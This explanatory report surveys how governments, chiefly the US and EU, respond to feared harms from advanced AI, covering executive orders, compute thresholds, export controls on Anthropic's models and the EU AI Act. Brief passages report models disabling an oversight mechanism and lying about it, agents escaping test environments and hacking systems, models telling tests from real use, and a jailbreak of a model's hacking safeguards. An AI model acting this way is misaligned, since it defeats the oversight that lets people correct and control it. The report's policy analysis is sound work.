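# How governments have responded to fears about transformative AI

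## What governments fear from advanced AI, and the tools they have

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Since 2023, governments have had to decide how to respond to the harms it might cause, the worst of which have mostly not happened. Some have passed laws, and others have set up testing bodies or tried to get ahead in building the technology. A few politicians want to ban the most advanced systems.

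The technology at issue is general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, making images and operating a computer. Older systems did one job, such as ranking search results. Under the European Commission's working test for its own law, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

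A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Companies adopted roughly that wording at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, but *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that there is no agreed definition. Some laws instead define the term by the amount of computation used in training, and some critics regard it as hype. The World Internet Conference, a China-led body, defines the frontier by capability alone in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) and includes agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

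Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Transformative AI need not be this capable, since a technology can transform an economy without exceeding human intelligence, as steam power did. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

### The harms

Officials cite three kinds of harm. Misuse means someone uses AI to do damage. Malfunction means the system fails or acts against its makers' intentions. Disruption of society means many people use AI more or less as intended, but the combined effect is bad. This division follows *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The report calls the third kind "systemic risk". This causes a good deal of confusion because EU law uses the same phrase for large-scale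 harm from the most advanced models, including loss of control.

Long-run risks are severe harms that people expect from more capable future AI but have not yet observed. Each of the three kinds of harm includes some long-run risks.

| Kind of harm | Already observed | Long-run risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | Scams, blackmail, sexual images without consent, AI-assisted hacking by criminals and state-linked groups | A novice making a biological or chemical weapon with AI's help |
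| Malfunction | Fabricated facts, faulty code, bad advice | Loss of control |
| Disruption of society | Weaker demand for junior workers in some exposed jobs, signs of weaker critical thinking among users | A large and lasting fall in wages and employment |

In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make weapons. These tests provide some evidence about what the models can do, but they don't show that anyone has used one in an attack.

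Loss of control is the most disputed of these fears. According to Bengio and colleagues, it would require a system to have abilities that let it undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a position from which it could do harm, such as access to cloud servers or a power grid. Laboratory work is relevant to the first two conditions. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. In an older experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had learned a goal that fitted its training but was not the one the researchers intended.

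Experts interpret this evidence very differently. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not yet operate autonomously for long enough to cause loss of control, but their evidence stops in December 2025 and their judgement is now dated. A World Internet Conference paper from November 2026 treats misuse, false information and failures of critical systems as present harms. It describes the triggers of catastrophe as still poorly understood, but recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and keeping a way to shut systems down.

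### How the subject reached governments

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January 2023 more than 100 million people were using it (Murray 2023, University of California). In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of the field. Mila, the Quebec institute Bengio founded, reported his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

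On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a shorter, one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, joined by fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. With the heads of companies building the technology among the signatories, ministers could no longer treat the warning as the worry of outsiders.

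President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It rested on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the Commerce Department had to require reports from any company that was building, or meant to build, a "dual-use foundation model". The order used that term for a large, broadly capable model that performs well at tasks posing a serious security risk. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception, so a version of loss of control was already in a US federal instrument in 2023. Companies had to tell the government about:

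- training runs under way or in preparation, and the security around them
- who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, covering biological weapons, software attacks and self-replication among other things
- any very large computing cluster, with its location and total power.

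Until the department set better criteria, developers had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The reporting threshold for computing clusters was 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days. The order required reporting but gave no official the power to refuse permission for a model.

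President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, fifteen months after it was issued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Another order that month, published in the Federal Register (2025), directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the rescinded order.

Concern rose again in 2026 as AI began to speed up AI research. In *'I was seriously wrong'*, Croxton (2026) reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. Reuters noted in December that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The US government made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. It also asked developers, through Executive Order 14409, to submit such models for review before release.

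### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

1. Research and advice. The state pays for studies and expert staff, and ministers remain free to ignore both. Several countries have an AI security institute, a government body that tests advanced models and advises ministers.
2. Voluntary commitments. Companies promise in public to take certain precautions, and a company that breaks its word risks mainly its reputation. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which typically take the form "if a model reaches this level of ability, we will add these safeguards".
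3. Disclosure and incident reporting. The law makes developers tell the government what they are building and what has gone wrong. Executive Order 14110 belonged here. Among 24 countries that the World Internet Conference authors assessed, fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.
4. Pre-release testing. Government or outside evaluators examine a model before its release. The result is only as good as the test, and Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use.
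5. Liability. Courts make a developer pay for harm afterwards, and the prospect of paying encourages care beforehand. The incentive is weakest for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns.
6. Export control. The state stops chips, equipment or models from reaching certain countries. This works best for goods with few suppliers, and advanced AI chips are such a good.
7. Licensing. A developer may not build or release a model without government permission, so the company has to show that the model is safe enough. Executive Order 14409, in the Congressional Research Service's reading, stops short of this.
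8. Emergency stop powers. Officials order a company to halt a training run or withdraw a model that people already use. They have to notice the danger in time, and no order can recall a model whose weights anyone has been free to download.
9. Prohibition. The law forbids a class of system altogether, whoever builds it and whatever precautions the builder offers.

The ranking is rough. A licence that officials always grant restricts a company less than a liability rule with ruinous damages, and pre-release testing can be voluntary or required before sale.

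### Compute thresholds

Most of the stronger tools must specify which models they cover. They usually do this with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Computation is a convenient proxy for ability because, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) sets out, officials can count and detect it, and the chips come from a concentrated supply chain. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

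For a language model the usual approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about 2 of these, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more.

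Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 6 × 10^25, operations. The model would carry extra duties in the EU, where the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. It would fall below the 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110 and several later US texts, so those rules would not apply to it.

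This invented example is close to a real case. The research group Epoch AI estimates, from the model's parameters and data, that training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Solving the formula for tokens implies about 15.6 trillion.

Many developers publish neither figure. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe a second method, which estimates computation from the hardware a developer used, but outsiders often lack that information too. In such cases, Epoch AI estimates computation from a model's test scores, and its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, the hypothetical model could have used anywhere from 2.7 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26 operations, a range that includes the American threshold.

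A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. The first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. Regulators would have to supervise them all or keep raising the threshold.

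Missing a dangerous model is the more serious failure. *The Closing Window* (2026) says a training threshold depends on two conditions: advanced models must require large clusters that someone monitors, and models below the threshold must stay harmless. Techniques for spreading one training run across many small sites threaten the first condition. The second is already becoming harder to meet, mainly because developers can now improve a model's abilities after training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or makes many attempts. The second model would be a factor of ten below even the European threshold.

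Other routes to capable AI take even less computation. A small model can learn by imitating the outputs of a large one. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with further training, typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A developer can also turn a modest model into a capable agent by giving it tools and a memory. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for any given level of ability.

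Ansari would keep thresholds as a first screen and add checks on how people run models after training. That seems the right use for thresholds, which are easy to apply and identify the largest projects, though a model below the threshold may still be dangerous. Defining the frontier by capability, as the World Internet Conference paper does, avoids the calculation but relies entirely on tests, which have their own problems.

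### The question that divides governments

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, but one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to harm. Roughly, acting early is worthwhile if the expected damage a rule would prevent exceeds the cost of the rule. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely the harm is or how much of it a rule would prevent. Governments usually handle such uncertainty by waiting and correcting course later, but they might not be able to do so after a true loss of control over AI.

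Governments disagree about how to respond to a severe harm from AI that may not happen. The Trump administration holds that the state should speed up AI development and intervene only for national security. The European Union, South Korea and some US states have written developers' duties into law, and some members of Congress want to do the same. Britain and Japan prefer to test and learn before they legislate, while China's government directs AI development itself. Some legislators and campaigners want to ban or pause the development of superintelligence. Others argue that policy should address the harms people already suffer rather than predicted catastrophes.

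## The view that the state should speed AI up and step in only for national security

The Trump administration sees leadership in AI as a form of security. Its officials warn most about a rival, above all China, building the most capable systems first. They think broad safety rules make this more likely by slowing American companies down. They accept that particular models may be dangerous, and want to deal with each danger as it appears, using powers the government already has.

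### The case for speed

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is the fullest statement of this view. Three of President Trump's advisers signed it: Michael Kratsios (science and technology), David Sacks (AI and cryptocurrency) and Marco Rubio (national security). They argued that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military advantages. They compared the contest to the space race.

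America's AI Action Plan opposed broad rules partly on the grounds that AI was at too early a stage for state or federal bureaucracy. It also quoted Vice President JD Vance, who had told a summit in Paris that onerous regulation would unfairly favour established companies and paralyse a promising technology. Under the plan, agencies would look for federal rules to repeal, consider a state's AI laws when awarding funding, and speed up permits for data centres and chip factories. The plan called the choice between releasing a model openly and keeping it closed "fundamentally up to the developer". In December 2025 Trump signed a further order aimed at state AI laws.

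The advisers warned that the most powerful systems might soon create new risks of cyberattack and of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They wanted CAISI, the AI security institute inside the Commerce Department, to test frontier models in partnership with the companies. Testing also had a competitive use, because American models were ahead and their abilities showed what adversaries would soon have.

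On biology, the advisers went beyond partnership and proposed that any institution taking federal research money be required to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. They wanted this enforced rather than left to self-certification. So the administration was willing to propose a binding rule where the danger was narrow and federal funding let it enforce one.

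The advisers conceded in the plan that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain a particular output. They proposed a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (working out why a model does what it does), control and resistance to attack. Their stated reason was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake.

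This approach depends on officials noticing a specific danger in time and having a power suited to dealing with it. Both conditions became harder to meet in 2026.

### Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, a leading American AI company, announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human steering.

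One of the flaws had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, even though automated tests had run the line of code containing it five million times. Mythos also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

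Anthropic withheld the model from the public. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that defenders could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, expected other companies to have comparable systems within a few months, and Chinese models with downloadable weights to follow a year to a year and a half later.

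Federal officials reacted within days. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of large banks to warn them about the model (Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say*, 2026). Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, had long accused Anthropic of scaremongering, but he said the company's warning about hacking was "more on the real side" (Boak and O'Brien, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, 2026). On 17 April the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bessent joined them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

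The meeting was awkward because Anthropic and the government were fighting in court. The company had wanted an assurance that the Pentagon would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be able to use them in any way it considered lawful. In February Trump announced that the government would stop doing business with Anthropic, and Hegseth sought to declare it a supply-chain risk, which Boak and O'Brien describe as unprecedented for an American company. In March a federal judge blocked enforcement of Trump's directive. The dispute later made it hard for outsiders to tell whether the administration was treating Anthropic as a security problem or as an opponent.

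### The order Trump called off, and the one he signed

On 5 May CAISI announced voluntary agreements with several developers for access to their models before release, according to the consultancy EY. The White House was also drafting an executive order. Fortune (2026) reported that the draft would let companies submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes a leaked copy with the same 90-day limit.

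Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May with company leaders beside him. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Twelve days later he signed a version with a 30-day window. The text of Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

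1. The agencies build a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at hacking and related cyber tasks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
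4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get the model early, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The 30 days in the order come before release to the trusted partners, although ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes them as coming before public release. The public may therefore wait considerably longer than 30 days, and the order puts no limit on how long the partner stage can last.

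Under the order's best-known clause, "nothing in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The clause covers only the section on frontier models. A standard clause at the end of the order preserves all the powers that agencies already hold under other laws, including export control. Officials could therefore stop a model's release while fully complying with the order.

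Trump's order works quite differently from Biden's Executive Order 14110.

| | Order 14110 (Biden, 2023) | Order 14409 (Trump, 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Broadly capable models, with a public compute threshold | Models the NSA director designates, using a classified benchmark |
| Developers' duty | Report on training, security and test results | None; they may offer access |
| Dangers covered | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Advanced cyber capabilities |
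| Power to refuse a release | None | None in the order itself |

The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, pointed out that a voluntary scheme could fail if major developers declined to take part, the criteria covered too few models, or the review was too short to find the risks. A federal store of sensitive model details would also attract spies and hackers.

The rest of the order was mostly about cyber defence. Officials had to set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate how government and industry find software flaws and distribute patches. Trump also told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

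### The government as a customer

On 5 June Trump signed a companion document on the government's own use of AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its four headings are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. It directs military and intelligence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay", buy from several suppliers, and adapt commercial products where they can.

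Agencies must also ensure that no company can switch off, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, though agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum names no company, but its terms closely fit the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The memorandum also bars unlawful surveillance and requires AI systems to operate within the law, but officials would judge what is lawful, which was roughly Hegseth's position in the dispute.

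### How an export control became a release control

Anthropic released two models on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only trusted partners could use it. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. After the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using either model.

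HSF Kramer, a law firm, says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic complained that the directive did not specify the security concern.

American export controls also cover releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. The directive on Claude Fable 5 covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). An online service usually knows a customer's email address and payment card, but neither proves citizenship. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Because the directive took effect immediately, the company cut off access for everyone, including Americans.

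A rule that on paper applied only to foreigners therefore worked as an order to withdraw a product. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* quotes a comment that export controls were the government's "closest thing to pulling the plug". HSF Kramer says this was the first time officials had used export controls to cut foreigners off from a frontier model, since earlier controls had mostly concerned chips and computing hardware. The firm connects the episode to the Commerce Department's growing use of "is informed" letters. These letters tell a single company that it needs a licence to export a particular product, and the government can impose and lift such requirements quickly.

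The effect may not last, because Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. A company that can check citizenship could obey the next directive by cutting off only foreigners, with little effect on its American customers.

The shutdown lasted about two and a half weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* ties the decision to security commitments from Anthropic, which had promised the government early access to its models and their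 safeguards, fast warnings about successful attacks on those safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

It is unclear whether the danger justified the directive. Anthropic reran the exploit demonstration on eight other models, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce it. If that is right, attackers could get elsewhere anything the directive kept from them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, although it also reports that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

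Officials still had some reason to be alarmed. Fable 5 contained the full abilities of Mythos 5 behind filters, and someone had got past one within days. Nobody could know immediately whether the gap was small. Pausing access while they checked seems defensible. It is harder to defend not telling the company what was wrong, and using a rule about nationality to address a worry about safeguards.

The directive also hurt other businesses. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over its lost access. Anthropic decided to negotiate instead of challenging the directive in court, so its dispute produced no ruling on whether the Commerce Department may use export law in this way.

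### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners instead of holding the open launch it had planned. The company said it had narrowed the launch at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". OpenAI also said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

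Nobody has reported a formal order to OpenAI. The process had no published standard either, because the framework that Executive Order 14409 called for was not due until 1 August.

The administration reportedly finished that framework in early August and declined to publish it. Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unpublished on 13 October. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to the document, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

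The framework reportedly exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. The exemption fits the Action Plan, in which the administration treated American open models as a strategic asset that could become the world's standard. It is harder to reconcile with the reason for the reviews, since nobody can withdraw an open model after its release. If Clark's forecast is right, open models with Mythos-level hacking skills will exist by late 2027 or early 2028, and the first will be Chinese and therefore not subject to American review.

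### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner made the charge most fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party. (He also wrote the Lawfare article on the unpublished framework.) He argues that the administration now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. Congress has passed no law giving the administration that role. He worries particularly about favouritism, since a president could secretly give one party's campaign early access to a powerful model, or hold back a company whose competitor his family had invested in.

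The administration's reply is in the order itself, which makes participation voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, adds that the order could not have created such a requirement anyway, because a mandatory permit needs a statute, the order invokes none, and courts would quickly stop any attempt to enforce such a permit.

That defence works for the order but not for the directive of 12 June, which was issued under export law and bound Anthropic immediately. The phrase "licensing without a statute" is therefore slightly inaccurate, because the directive did have a statute behind it. But Congress wrote that statute to govern exports, and it contains no test for whether a model is safe enough to release.

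The OpenAI case is less clear because the company agreed to a request, and no one can know what would have happened if it had refused. But its managers had just watched a competitor lose its main product at 90 minutes' notice, and they would have been reckless to treat the request as optional. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes the limited launch as the government's decision.

Conner is less convincing when he describes the export controls as a way of punishing companies that do not comply. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had shown the government the model before its release and worked with officials to reduce the risks. The directive followed the Amazon report, so it looks more like a reaction to new information than a penalty for refusing to take part. This is hardly reassuring for other developers, because a company could cooperate voluntarily and still lose its product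 three days after launch.

Similar complaints came from the right. On the day of OpenAI's limited launch, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order an involuntary preapproval system. It objected mainly that nobody, including the officials who gave approval, knew what a company had to do to get it. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, said officials had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they now needed, which led to an "almost vibes-based system". Axios' *AI+ Government* called it a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without clear rules.

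There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret. If a hacking benchmark were published, developers could train their models to score below the threshold, and attackers might learn which skills the government fears most. But these risks do not explain why companies and the public cannot know who decides, how long a decision takes or how to appeal.

The arrangement also has an economic cost that should matter to the administration by its own standards. In a passage reproduced by Willison (2026), the policy analyst Dean Ball argued that AI companies depend on the few months after a release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Each week of delay uses up some of that time. Investors in data centres also assume that the companies can sell to nearly the whole world, and a model that only a hundred approved firms can use would not pay for those centres. Ball knows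 the policy well because he helped draft the Action Plan, but he has since joined OpenAI, which has an interest in faster approvals (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*).

In June and July 2026, the government could in practice block the release of the most capable American models. But the two cases came within a month, before the framework existed, and they do not establish a permanent system. Releases have also continued, and by October Anthropic was offering a newer model, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals it had vetted.

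Some of the critics and companies involved want the government to have a similar power, but one set out in law. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process. It has since called for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. The administration has kept the power but avoided a statute, so it can act quickly but others can't predict how it will act.

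### What the policy does about loss of control

The order classifies a model as a covered frontier model based only on its cyber abilities. It would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but skilled at deceiving its supervisors, whereas Biden's order would have. The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift from AI safety, which includes giving systems human values, to AI security, which includes protecting them from attackers.

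The cyber benchmark is still somewhat relevant because it tests hacking skill, and a system that escaped human control would probably need to break into other computers. It does not measure whether a model tends to use that skill against its operators, and a model that is very good at hacking might be entirely obedient.

Timing is also a problem, because the review concerns models that are about to go to partners, and a model can cause trouble while it is still inside the company. Conner mentions numerous disclosed incidents in which AI models hacked other systems without permission. The order lets a developer approach the government about a model under development, but only to find out whether it qualifies as a covered model.

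The White House came closer to addressing loss of control in the national security memorandum. The memorandum defines controllability, which is nearly the opposite, as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". National security agencies must prioritise research on controllability and make sure that the AI they adopt has it. A company training a more powerful model for the commercial market has no equivalent duty under either document.

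The administration would probably answer that it can respond to other dangers when there is evidence of them, as it did with hacking. It had some warning with Mythos, because Anthropic announced the model's abilities and held it back while defenders prepared. It might get no comparable warning of a system that people could no longer correct, and once such a system existed, an order to its developer might achieve nothing. The administration's next formal statement may come from its Super Intelligence Force, which was formed in October 2026 and is due to report in early February 2027.

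## The view that developers' duties should be written into law: the European Union and South Korea

The European Union's lawmakers first set out what developers of advanced models must do, then gave officials the power to impose fines a year later. South Korea has a much milder law of the same kind. Supporters of this approach think a government should settle developers' duties before trouble comes. In the Fable 5 case, by contrast, American officials had to improvise after it had arrived.

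One argument for legal duties is that companies are poor judges of their own risks. A developer that delays a release bears the whole cost of the delay, while the public shares the damage if the release goes badly. Competition makes this worse. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, says in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that even staff at AI labs "feel powerless to control the pace of change". If every developer has the same duties, a company doesn't lose out to competitors by being careful.

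Supporters also want a regulator that already has legal powers when something goes wrong. In the spring of 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, wanted to examine Anthropic's Mythos model but had no power to require access. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI had offered access to its own new model, but Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that Anthropic agreed in June to share Mythos, after months of requests. By then, a Commission spokesman had said that the EU would ensure access, if needed, once its powers began in August.

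### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of models on sale by that date have until August 2027 to comply. The rules cover any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

Every developer of a general-purpose model has some ordinary duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out. It must:

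- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, for officials who ask
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training material.

Developers who release a model under an open licence, with its weights public, escape the first two.

The heavier duties apply to all models with "systemic risk", including open ones. The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that could spread widely and significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, rights or society as a whole. Models above 10^25 operations are presumed to pose systemic risk. Their developers must notify the Commission, but can argue that their model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, which offers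 some protection against the weaknesses of compute thresholds.

*Article 55*, as reproduced by RGPD, requires the developer of such a model to test it by recognised methods, including attempts to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attackers.

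Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, emphasised before the powers took effect that companies must evaluate advanced models before putting them on the EU market (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). This is not licensing, because the developer does the evaluating and no official has to approve the release.

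### The Code of Practice

"Assess and mitigate systemic risks" is too vague an instruction for an engineer to follow, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice, which it published in July 2025. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists Yoshua Bengio among the chairs. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the legal duties behind the Code, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

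The safety chapter works roughly as follows:

1. The company writes a framework that states in advance how it will measure risks and what level it will accept.
2. It identifies the risks of a particular model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four that a company must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation.
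3. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is.
4. If a risk is above the accepted level, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It must not go ahead until the risk is acceptable.
5. It sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report explaining its reasoning.
6. It monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of the company.

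The Code lists several possible sources of loss of control, including deception, self-replication, a model's resistance to having its goals changed, and models that improve other models. It covers dangers that Trump's order leaves out, because the order's test is only about cybersecurity.

The weak point is step 4, because the company itself decides how much risk is acceptable, which fits poorly with the argument that companies cannot judge their own risks. The Code partly compensates by requiring independent outside evaluators in most cases, and the AI Office can challenge the company's reasoning. But a regulator is still at a disadvantage when it has to find the flaw in a long report written by the model's developer.

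Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is the most prominent company to have refused. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more, and that other companies can expect more requests for information.

### What officials can do since August 2026

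Until 2 August 2026 the AI Office could only talk to developers, but it can now demand documents from them. If it still has questions after reading these, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, with access to the model and its source code. It can then ask for changes.

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission "may request" that a developer reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models in the European market and that its powers go no further than fines. Article 93 contradicts his first claim, but the second is closer to right because the penalty for refusing a request is a fine.

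The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a developer had a turnover of €20 billion last year and negligently failed to assess a serious risk:

3% × €20 billion = €600 million

The limit in this case is €600 million, because that is more than the fixed sum of €15 million. The fixed sum matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with €100 million in sales could in theory owe 15% of that.

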